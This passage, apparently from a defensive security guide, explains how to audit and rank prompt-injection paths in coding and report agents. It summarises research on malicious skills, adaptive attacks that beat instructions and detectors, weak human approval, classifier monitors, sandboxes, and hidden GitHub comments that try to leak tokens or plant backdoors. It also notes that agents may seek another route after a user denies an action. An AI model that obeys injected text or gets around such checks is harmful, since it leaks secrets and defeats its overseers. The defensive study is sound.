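In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined code analysis with live runs. Their program, TrustProbe, starts from a single entry point, the text of an installed skill. In the code of 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw and Cline, it found 1,566 call paths (chains of functions) that end in a sensitive operation. Many of these call paths can belong to one path in the team's matrix.

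For each call path, a model wrote a plausible skill with a unique marker in one of its fields, and TrustProbe had the agent load it. If the attempt failed, the model could revise the skill and try again. A call path counted as confirmed only if the sensitive operation ran, the marker appeared in its arguments, and the program had followed the predicted chain of functions. Wang and colleagues then checked for a real effect, such as a changed file or a request arriving at a server they controlled.

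The agents reached 1,150 of the 1,566 call paths (73.4%), but only 104 (6.6%) passed all the checks and had a verified harmful effect. In 49 of those, the skill could inject a command. This drop is a reason to be cautious with any matrix, because an agent can read a skill and then run a command that the skill's author doesn't control.

However, the 6.6% isn't the chance that a given path is exploitable. TrustProbe spent at most eight rounds of revision or 15 minutes on each group of call paths, and it used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A longer search might have confirmed more. But the agents ran with permissive settings and almost no sandboxing, so a more cautious set-up might block some of the 104.

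Wang and colleagues also ran LLMSmith, an earlier program that only reads code, on the four agents written in Python. It found five of the 20 vulnerabilities that TrustProbe had confirmed in them and raised 328 false alarms. The comparison favours TrustProbe because LLMSmith looks for only three dangerous functions and TrustProbe's own findings served as the ground truth. Even so, a team would probably give up before finding the five real vulnerabilities among LLMSmith's 333 reports.

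In another experiment, they took the 104 successful skills and pasted the same instructions into an ordinary user message instead of installing them. Only 33 still worked. Several of the agents tell the model to read and follow a matching skill, but they don't do this for a pasted message. Chance may explain some of the drop, since the comparison starts from runs that had already succeeded and agents behave differently from run to run. Even so, the same text can be more or less dangerous depending on how it arrives, so a team that receives it both as a skill and as a web page should give it two rows in the matrix.

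### What a small team can afford

A manual matrix, code analysis and log reading each leave different gaps:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual matrix | Which entry points and actions the known tools, accounts and stores could join | Anything absent from the lists, and flaws inside a tool's code | People's time |
| Reading the code | How a tool call can lead to a command, file or network request | What the model does with outside text, and most permissions set outside the code | Little computing, but a lot of time on false alarms |
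| Reading the logs | Which text reached a session and what the agent did next | Paths that no logged session used, and often links between sessions | Complete logs, and time to read them |

The matrix should come first because it's the only one of the three that can cover a path nobody has used yet. It overcounts paths because it assumes that any text in an agent's context could influence any of the agent's actions, but an audit should err toward counting too many.

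Code scanning is fast enough to add to the audit. Agent Audit scans a 22,000-line project in about a second, and Cui ran AgentSecGraph on all 67 repositories in 51 minutes on a laptop. The team should scan the tools and servers it wrote itself and spend its time on findings that fall on a path in the matrix.

Reading every log by hand isn't realistic. NeuroTaint automates this, but it plugs into LangChain and similar frameworks, so a team that uses Codex or Claude Code would probably have to convert its logs first. The logs also lack some necessary information. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 11 agents tracked at runtime whether a tool call's arguments came from a skill or from the user.

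A small team can use its logs more selectively, to check the cells it has struck. If text from a cell's entry point appears in the context of an agent that can perform that cell's action, the team was wrong to strike the cell, but finding no such log is only weak evidence that the team was right.

For joins through storage, the team can borrow the marker idea from NeuroTaint and TrustProbe. Someone submits a remark containing a harmless made-up word through the customer form, waits for the next monthly report, and searches the database, the wiki and the agents' logged contexts for that word. A customer's text can reach every place where the word appears. The word may vanish when an agent summarises the remark, so a search that finds nothing isn't a reason to strike the cell. The team would need a live injection trial to learn whether the model would obey an instruction that travelled the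 same way, because a marker can't show that.

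## Judging approvals, sandboxes and filters

The matrix treats a push that needs a developer's approval the same as one that happens unattended. Before the team ranks its paths, it has to decide how much each barrier lowers the risk of the paths it sits on.

A barrier is weaker if it relies on a model's judgement. A system prompt that forbids pushing to the main branch works only if the model follows it, and injected text in the same context can lead the model to ignore it. An access token without push rights doesn't have this weakness. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports the rule that "the model is never the control". The rule comes from September 2026 guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and three AWS specialists.

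A check that runs in a separate program may still rely on a model, as injection detectors and automatic approval do. An attacker can then try to find wording that misleads that model.

| Barrier | What makes the decision | Evidence to demand | Cost in usefulness | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and delimiters | The agent's own model | Trials in which someone rewords the text after each failure | Usually small, but varies by model | Very little |
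| Injection detector | Another model | The same trials, plus false alarms on the team's own issues and documents | Loses some harmless text | A little, mainly against crude attempts |
| Human approval | A person | What the prompt displays, how often it appears, and which rules skip it | Interruptions | Some for rare, specific requests, none where a rule skips the prompt |
| Automatic approval | Another model | Miss rates on injected actions, and a list of actions that skip the check | A few wrong blocks | Some, for the actions it checks |
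| Limits on tools and credentials | The service or a rule-based program | A refused call made directly with the agent's credential | Tasks that need the missing right | Enough to strike the path if nothing else permits the action |
| Sandbox and network allowlist | The operating system or a proxy | A blocked attempt by a program that the agent started | Upkeep for every new tool or site | High for what it blocks, none for what it permits |
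| Separating data from control | An ordinary program that runs a fixed plan | The code that keeps them apart, and a list of values outsiders can still change | Tasks that nobody can plan in advance | High against new actions, lower against altered values |

### Instructions and delimiters

The easiest defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions in outside text. Spotlighting adds delimiters to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. These methods let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a search program that kept rewording the attacks based on what had worked, and more than 95% succeeded against each method.

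In tests of 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers, adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations had reported attack success near zero for most of the 12. Training the model to resist didn't help much either. Fixed attacks succeeded against one fine-tuned model 2% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

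Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and often feedback on each attempt, so these figures don't measure a casual attacker's chance of success. But an attacker may not need that much. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models with a program that improves attacks using few queries. Against many of the defences, the program's attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Some defences held up, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

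Two other results from 2026 look more favourable to instructions. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attack trials on 19 models and found that strengthening the instructions was the most effective single defence it tried, although the effect on usefulness varied between models. Shi and colleagues put security warnings into tool descriptions and had the model reconsider each call before making it. The attack success rate fell from 56.61% to 0.04%.

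Neither result conflicts much with the 2025 study. *INFUSE* used 56 set attack scenarios, and Shi and colleagues got these figures from 792 prepared prompts on GPT-4o, an old model. Oddly, in their figures a warning about the wrong kind of vulnerability cut the success rate to 9.89%, while a correct but general warning cut it only to 21.63%. Perhaps any specific warning makes the model more careful. Such warnings are easy to add, but they don't justify moving a path down a team's ranking.

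### Injection detectors

A detector scans text on its way to the agent and flags anything that looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors with adapted attacks, which got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attacking program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone posting a GitHub issue wouldn't normally get.

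The larger problem is that many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate text. False alarms are probably worse in an issue tracker, where people routinely ask each other to run commands to reproduce a bug.

The detector also has to suit the kind of text it checks. *INFUSE* found that classifiers built to keep chat conversations safe did poorly on text planted in an agent's environment. The detector has to be on the path the text takes, too, since a scanner for web pages won't check a customer's remark that arrives through a database binding.

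Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Detectors might catch a bulk campaign that posts the same text to dozens of repositories, but they should count for much less on a path that a determined attacker would want to use.

### Approval by people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. How people respond to a harmful request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

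The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval. But even if developers caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The respondents were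 volunteers describing their own habits, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general, but they suggest that a security briefing won't fix the problem.

Evidence from code review is weaker. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that repeat reviewers' approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent, with almost no change for Codex and Cursor. Either habit or better code could explain the rise, and the study had too few overlapping cases to distinguish between them.

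Often nobody reviews an agent's action before it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

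The auditor should therefore read each developer's settings before counting approval as a safeguard. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow every Python or Node command, which in practice means any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

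The scope of a single approval also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which Alice approves a reply to an email. If her approval covers the next use of the mail tool, an injected call can run first, send her private data and use up the approval, so her reply never goes out. If it covers the exact message, the monitor refuses an injected call with different contents. The equivalent for a push is to approve a named commit to a named branch. Developers who read changes before accepting them may also be more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, they less often allowed destructive commands or access to secrets without checking.

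Refusing a request doesn't always stop the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) raises the question of what "deny" means when the agent can look for another way to do the same thing. For example, a developer who refuses a push may next get a prompt to approve a script that pushes.

### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. It has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, so a team that relies on human approval should check that a person still approves actions.

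Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text in a public issue therefore can't influence the classifier directly. An attacker has to get the agent to attempt something that looks like part of the user's task. This makes the classifier a better barrier than a detector that reads the hostile text.

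In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier evaluation by Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, a small loss of usefulness. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Because that last sample is so small, the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

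The most impressive figure is the least informative about the classifier, because too few attacks succeeded with the permission checks off to show how much auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not the ones tested.

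Auto mode's classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that people can review them later through version control. A path that ends in a changed source file should therefore get no credit for auto mode. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions, many of them file edits of this kind. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, so the percentage isn't a normal error rate, and the report is second-hand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

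### Limits on tools and credentials

Rittenhouse, Johnson and their co-authors describe denying tool calls by default as the most critical design pattern for securing agents. Before each call, a policy engine, an ordinary program that applies written rules, checks what the call would touch and what could go wrong. It refuses any call that no rule permits. A person reviews high-impact actions however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended.

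The default matters because a list of forbidden calls covers only those its writer thought of. If a plugin update adds a tool, a deny-by-default policy blocks it until someone allows it. The shell is the weak spot because it can do most of what the other tools do, so the policy has to restrict shell commands or the team needs a sandbox around the shell.

According to Help Net Security, the guidance also warns against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. The example team's report agent has all three. The team could remove the mail tool and have a plain script send the finished report to the sales team's fixed address. The agent could then no longer reply to customers on its own, but that was not part of its task.

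If an agent needs a dangerous tool for part of its work, safety depends on when the monitor withdraws that tool. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof for a monitor that, by the time of the first untrusted read, has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could use. Under that condition, the agent leaks nothing beyond what it would reveal if its model never followed outside text. If the agent instead reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its mail tool, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the secret still exposes whatever the agent already had in memory.

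The proof covers only leaks, not other harm such as deleted files. It assumes that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance and that an injection triggers one call at a time, so it doesn't apply to coding agents that choose each step as they go. The advice about order still makes sense for those agents. The team can start the coding agent without a push token, let it read the issue and prepare the fix, and have a developer push the result.

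The drawback is that an agent can't send a reply after reading a message, even when its task requires one. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call would pass his security test, so the team must check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### Sandboxes, allowlists and protected files

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three controls as mandatory for coding agents:

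- Block network connections except to known-good destinations. Otherwise injected text can make the agent send out secrets and source code, or open a remote shell for the attacker.
- Block writes outside the project folder. Some files there run automatically when a terminal opens, and others decide where programs send data, so changing one can give an attacker a lasting foothold or a way out of the sandbox.
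- Block writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. These files can define commands that run outside the sandbox, and instruction files shape every later session.

NVIDIA wants configuration files to be edited only by a person, by hand, and not by the agent even with the user's approval. This would stop injected text from getting an agent to rewrite its own instruction file, even when a tired developer would have approved the change. For other exceptions, such as a new network connection, NVIDIA wants approval every time rather than one approval that covers many later uses.

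The operating system should enforce limits on network access and file writes, because a check inside the agent's own software covers only the tool call and can't control what a script starts once it is running. To test these limits, the auditor should have a program launched by the agent try to reach an unlisted site and write outside the project. The auditor should repeat the test for each MCP server, since the agent's sandbox may not cover them.

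Sandboxes don't stop harm through permitted routes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. Many teams will also have to allow access to GitHub, where an injected instruction can make the agent post a stolen key in a public comment. The agent must also be able to write source code, so an attacker may get a bad change into the project without the agent writing outside the project folder. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly makes the user responsible for dealing with manipulated output.

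The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic calls it safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting sandboxed commands run without asking cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts, people may read the ones that remain.

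### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

A more thorough approach is to build the agent so that outside text can't choose its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

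In the simplest design pattern, the model picks from a fixed set of actions and never receives their results. In *plan-then-execute*, the model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. In *map-reduce*, a separate model call reads each document and can return only a narrow answer, such as yes or no. In the *dual LLM* pattern, one model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while another reads outside text but has no tools. In *code-then-execute*, the planning model writes a whole program. *Context minimisation* removes the user's prompt once it is no longer needed, in case the user pasted in something hostile.

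Even when an agent's plan is fixed, an attacker can still change the data it handles. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email contains.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, tries to close this gap. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. A quarantined model extracts values from outside text, and an interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. For example, if the program uses an email address from a customer's remark as a recipient, the policy can block sending customer records there because the address came from an outsider.

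*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks. AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, which was a serious weakness in the tests of instructions and detectors. It matters less here because CaMeL's interpreter can block a forbidden flow without recognising the attack. False information that the policy allows can still mislead the agent. For example, a public comment can blame the wrong file for a bug, and the agent may then change that file.

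This approach suits coding agents less well than the figures suggest. These agents decide what to do next based on error messages and test results, so they can't plan everything at the start. Of the six patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only the dual LLM pattern to their software engineering agent. They also doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. A team can still use the patterns for narrow jobs. To sort issues, for example, a model without tools can read each issue and return a label, and an ordinary script can reject any output that isn't on a list of allowed labels.

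Later work has mostly tried to strengthen the guarantees. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python makes it hard to prove where information can flow, and *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of steps, so that software can check a plan before it runs. Dongol models 25 small agents and shows that the outcome can depend on details of the set-up. For example, withdrawing tools early doesn't help if an injection can overwrite a variable that the plan later sends. If a product is said to provide this kind of separation, an auditor should ask which values outside text can still set and which tool calls use them.

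## Ranking the paths

The example team's matrix has nine open paths, and their barriers differ widely. The team has only one person and a few days for the work, so it needs to know which path to work on first. Quick rules identify the agents that need attention but leave many paths tied. The published severity scores separate more cases, but sometimes in the wrong order. Roughly estimating each path's yearly loss takes longer but gives a better order.

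### Two quick rules

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out in one agent. Almost any outgoing request can send data out, including loading an image or showing the user a link to click. GitHub's MCP server offered all three by itself, since it could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests. The rule is still in use. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes posts from summer 2026, and the AWS and SANS guidance reported by Help Net Security repeats it.

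Willison's rule covers data theft but not other kinds of harm. An agent that reads public issues and can push to an open-source project may have no private data, but a stranger could still use it to put a backdoor into code that thousands of people install.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case by widening two of the three conditions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

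- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent that needs all three should be supervised through human approval or some other reliable check. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent works on production systems (B) and changes them (C), so its developers filter all its input by author to keep out untrusted text (A).

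The example team can apply this rule in a few minutes. The sorting job reads strangers' issues but has no private data and can only set labels, so it passes. The coding agent and the report agent have all three properties, so they fail. These are the right two agents to flag, but all nine open paths end at one of them, so the rule can't rank the paths.

The Rule of Two also does not distinguish among the agents that pass it. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram, which labels any two properties together "Safe". But Meta also says in its text that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning, and that the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

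Meta's rule can also miss stored text. It resets with each session because a new session starts with an empty context, but that session can still load customers' remarks from the wiki. If the team trusts the wiki because only staff can edit it, an agent that reads nothing else will seem to pass. The answer for property A should therefore come from the matrix, which follows text through storage. Meta's filter by author has the same weakness wherever a store has lost the author's name.

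### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate a software flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what account the attacker needs and how much damage follows. Version 4.0 scores damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems connected to it, which suits agents. CVSS can distinguish a public comment box from a page that only two colleagues can edit, because the attacker needs a different account for each. It has no input for how often the agent loads the text or the model follows it.

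OWASP has built an extension for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March, and Spektion, a security vendor, still gives version 0.8 as of mid-2026. AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

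The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tools and long-term memory. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

In one of OWASP's AIVSS examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factor sum is 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which brings the final score to 7.1. Most of that score comes from the agent's design, so OWASP advises limiting its autonomy or memory before patching the underlying flaw. AIVSS is probably best at identifying such design features.

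AIVSS is less useful for ordering paths, because agents score high on most of the ten factors and the uplift pushes every score toward 10. OWASP's ten worked examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 in CVSS but only from 7.1 to 10.0 in AIVSS. OWASP also tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, which reduces the ten examples to two groups, seven Critical and three High. A 7.0 therefore ties with an 8.9 but ranks above a 6.9.

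AIVSS can also rank paths in the wrong order, because even the strongest protection lowers a score by only a third. A path that would score 9.9 without protection still scores 6.6 when a sandbox stops all but one attempt in a thousand, which puts it ahead of an unprotected path that scores 6.0. Unless a successful attack on the first path does about a thousand times as much harm, the second should rank higher, other things being equal. OWASP set this limit because it thinks no protection removes an agent's risk entirely, and it calls the figure provisional.

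*Prompt Injection Surface Area Mapping*, an April 2026 practitioner's guide from tianpan.co, offers a simpler scheme. It rates each place where text enters on five factors: who creates the content, what the agent can do after reading it, whether the text loads without a user's request, whether it feeds other agents, and whether the resulting actions can be undone. These are good factors to check, and the one about other agents catches some joins that the quick rules miss.

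The guide gives no formula for combining its five factors. It gives top priority to places that rate high on the agent's abilities, exposure of other agents and user interaction, which leaves out who writes the text and whether the damage is reversible. A page that two colleagues can edit could therefore outrank a public comment box. The factors also don't cover barriers, so a path that ends in a good sandbox rates the same as one with no barriers.

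### How multiplied scores can reverse the order

Many teams rate likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means 0.1 to 1% a year and a 4 means 10 to 50%. A harm of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, and a 5 means more than $1 million. Two paths might then compare like this:

| | Path X | Path Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a success within a year | 12% (score 4) | 0.9% (score 2) |
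| Loss | $12,000 (score 3) | $5 million (score 5) |
| Product of the scores | 12 | 10 |
| Expected yearly loss | $1,440 | $45,000 |

Multiplying the scores ranks X first, although Y's expected loss is about 31 times as large. In this example, a harm score of 5 represents a loss hundreds of times larger than a score of 3 does, but it counts for less than twice as much in the product. Each score also covers a wide range, and X is near the bottom of both of its ranges.

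Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, proved that such errors can occur in risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine a likelihood score with a harm score. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his proof, adds that a matrix can order risks less accurately than random ordering would if likelihood tends to fall as harm rises. Security teams may well create this pattern on purpose, because a sensible team gives the fewest privileges to the agents that read the most text from strangers.

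In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*, Jones similarly objects that CVSS multiplies values that only express an order, so the errors compound. He calls adding more on top of a CVSS score "kind of fruitless". The FAIR Institute promotes a rival method that estimates losses in money. CVSS 4.0 no longer works by simple multiplication, but AIVSS multiplies its factors and builds on CVSS. OWASP itself warns that AIVSS scores aren't evenly spaced and shouldn't be averaged.

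A team that wants quick scores can round each estimate to a power of ten and add the exponents. A 1% chance per year becomes −2, and a $1 million loss becomes 6. The total is 4, which means an expected loss of about $10,000 a year. Rounding errors across several terms can combine to more than a factor of ten, so paths whose totals differ by one should count as tied.

### An estimate of yearly loss

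None of these schemes has a formula for a path. The one below isn't a published standard either. It uses the ordinary approach of risk analysis, which multiplies how often something goes wrong by what it costs, and splits "how often" into the stages an injection has to get through:

yearly loss = A × L × F × G × I

| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hostile texts placed at the entry point each year that ask for this path's action | Judgement, with some help from counts of real attacks |
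| L | Share of those texts that load into a session holding the privilege | Measurement, from logged contexts and marker words |
| F | Following rate, the share of loads in which the model attempts the action | Measurement, from trials |
| G | Share of attempts that the barriers let through | Measurement for sandboxes and credentials, partly judgement for people |
| I | Loss per success, in money or working hours | Judgement, by whoever would have to clean up |

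Take the path from issue comments to pushed code. Suppose the team expects one hostile comment every two years (A = 0.5), and the coding agent reads 30% of comments. The model follows the text 2% of the time, half of its attempts get past the barriers, and a bad commit would cost $200,000 to put right:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $300 a year

The $300 isn't a budget or a forecast. It is there to compare with the figures for the other paths.

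Some measured terms need adjusting because attackers don't behave like average users. If the agent reads 30% of all comments, an attacker will probably comment on an issue the agent is likely to read, so L should be higher than 30%. F should come from trials in which someone rewords the text after a failure.

Anthropic's study gives a starting point for G. If a team's developers behaved like the paid testers, approval prompts would let through about 86% of dangerous commands (G = 0.86), while auto mode would let through about 11%. If a path has two barriers, the team can multiply the barriers' rates only if the barriers fail independently. A request that the classifier passes as routine probably looks routine to the developer too, so the combined rate is likely to be higher than the product.

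Each barrier should count only once. A detector that removes text before the model reads it lowers L, while an approval prompt lowers G.

The formula rates each path separately because L, F, G and I can differ between actions that start from the same entry point. In the example team, a developer may have to approve a push that an issue comment causes, but nobody approves the email that the same comment can lead to through the changelog. With a single score for the comment box, the team wouldn't see this difference or know which barrier to improve.

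Another advantage of estimates in money over severity scores is that the team can add them up. For example, taking the mail tool away from the report agent closes three paths, so its value is the sum of their yearly losses. If two paths would lead to the same clean-up, the team should count the cost of that clean-up only once.

### Text that loads many times

The example above assumes that the agent reads a comment once, but a memory file can load in every session. If a text loads n times, the chance that the model follows it at least once lies in this range:

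F ≤ chance ≤ 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

The lower end applies if the model either always follows this text or never does, so further loads change nothing. The upper end applies if the loads are independent, in which case the chance of refusing every time is (1 − F)ⁿ. The range assumes that a refusal doesn't make the model more likely to follow the text next time.

With a following rate of 0.5% and 200 loads, the upper figure is 63%. Four developers who each start ten sessions a week would reach 200 loads in five weeks. With a following rate of 8.5% and only ten loads, the upper figure is 59%. So a text that the model almost always ignores can be as dangerous as one it follows 17 times as often, if the ignored text is in a file that loads much more often.

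The true figure is usually somewhere between the two ends, because some texts work better than others. Suppose one text in ten works 5% of the time and the other nine never work. The average following rate is again 0.5%, but the chance of at least one success after 200 loads is only about 10%, because the other nine fail however many times they are loaded. To tell which case applies, a team has to run the same text many times as well as many texts once.

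For stored text, L becomes the share of texts that load at least once, and the chance that the text is followed at least once replaces F. A barrier that decides afresh each time has another chance to fail on every attempt, so the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − (1 − F × G)ⁿ if loads are independent. For the text with a 0.5% following rate, approval by people who let through 86% of dangerous commands lowers the chance only from 63% to 58%. A classifier that lets through 11% lowers it to about 10%, or further if it judges the same call the same way each time.

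Limiting the number of loads also helps. An expiry date that cuts loads from 200 to ten lowers the upper figure for this text from 63% to 5%.

AIVSS scores barely reflect any of this. If an agent's memory lasts across sessions instead of for just one, its persistence factor rises from 0.5 to 1, which adds only 0.2 to the final score for a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.8.

### How often attackers try

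For public GitHub projects, estimating A in the formula now takes less guesswork than it did. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from late August 2025 to September 2026, for HTML comments addressed to AI agents. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent receives them with the rest of the text. After reviewing 5,251 candidates by hand, Nakibly and Babo counted 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

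Most of the other hidden text was harmless or even useful. Two-thirds of the 2,281 confirmed findings were notes that projects had written for their own agents.

The attacks were concentrated on well-known projects, with 19 of the 43 targeting repositories that belong to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. More than half addressed an agent that the project runs, usually to sort issues. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the set-up first. For example, one hidden comment on Google's Gemini CLI project was written to make the agent that looks for duplicate issues expose the build job's access token.

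Obscure projects are also exposed. A small Discord game bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One user sent a request through Discord with a hidden demand for a backdoor that would award that user a million points, and the agent received it in the issue the bot filed.

The count is too low in some ways because it leaves out visible injections and 30 hidden texts aimed at ordinary build scripts, and covers only a small sample of comments. But it may also overstate the number of serious attackers. Eleven of the 43 attacks came from a single account that posted the same bait in its own repositories, and six sent data to services that security researchers often use for testing.

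To estimate A from the count, suppose the example team receives 2,000 issues, pull requests and comments from outsiders each year. At the average rate, it would get 0.0006 attacks a year, or one about every 1,650 years. Gemini CLI had four in roughly a year, more than 6,000 times that rate. Most teams are probably closer to the lower rate, but the rate could rise quickly for a project that suddenly becomes popular or announces that an agent now sorts its issues. A also depends partly on the barriers, because attackers who study a project first may prefer one with weak barriers.

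A team counting attacks in its own tracker should expect many false alarms. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for typical attack phrases, and 116 of the 123 remaining candidates were false positives, often from people discussing prompt injection. Their language-model classifiers labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and manual review confirmed only 32 of them.

The evidence for web pages is harder to use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. This total includes attempts to detect bots, protect content from AI systems and improve somebody's reputation, so it isn't a count of attacks on developers. Google scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and also found many harmless examples in research papers and security articles. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt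 Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most of what it found looked like experiments or pranks. Without a starting number, the 32% rise can't be used to set a value for A. Comparable counts for customer forms, CSV imports and internal databases don't seem to exist.

Nakibly and Babo also provide some evidence about F. They replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the researchers stripped out the HTML comments, none of the five models carried out any. A team that uses a cheap model to sort issues shouldn't assume that it follows injected instructions at the same rate as a stronger one. Stripping HTML comments is also worthwhile, though an attacker can respond by moving the text to where people can see it.

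### Ranking without a good value for A

If nobody knows A, the team can leave it out and calculate the loss per hostile text, L × F × G × I. For the path from issue comments to pushed code, this is 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $600. For the path from customer remarks to emailed customer records, suppose every remark loads, the model again follows 2% of hostile texts, no barrier stops the email, and a leak costs $50,000. The loss per hostile text is then $1,000.

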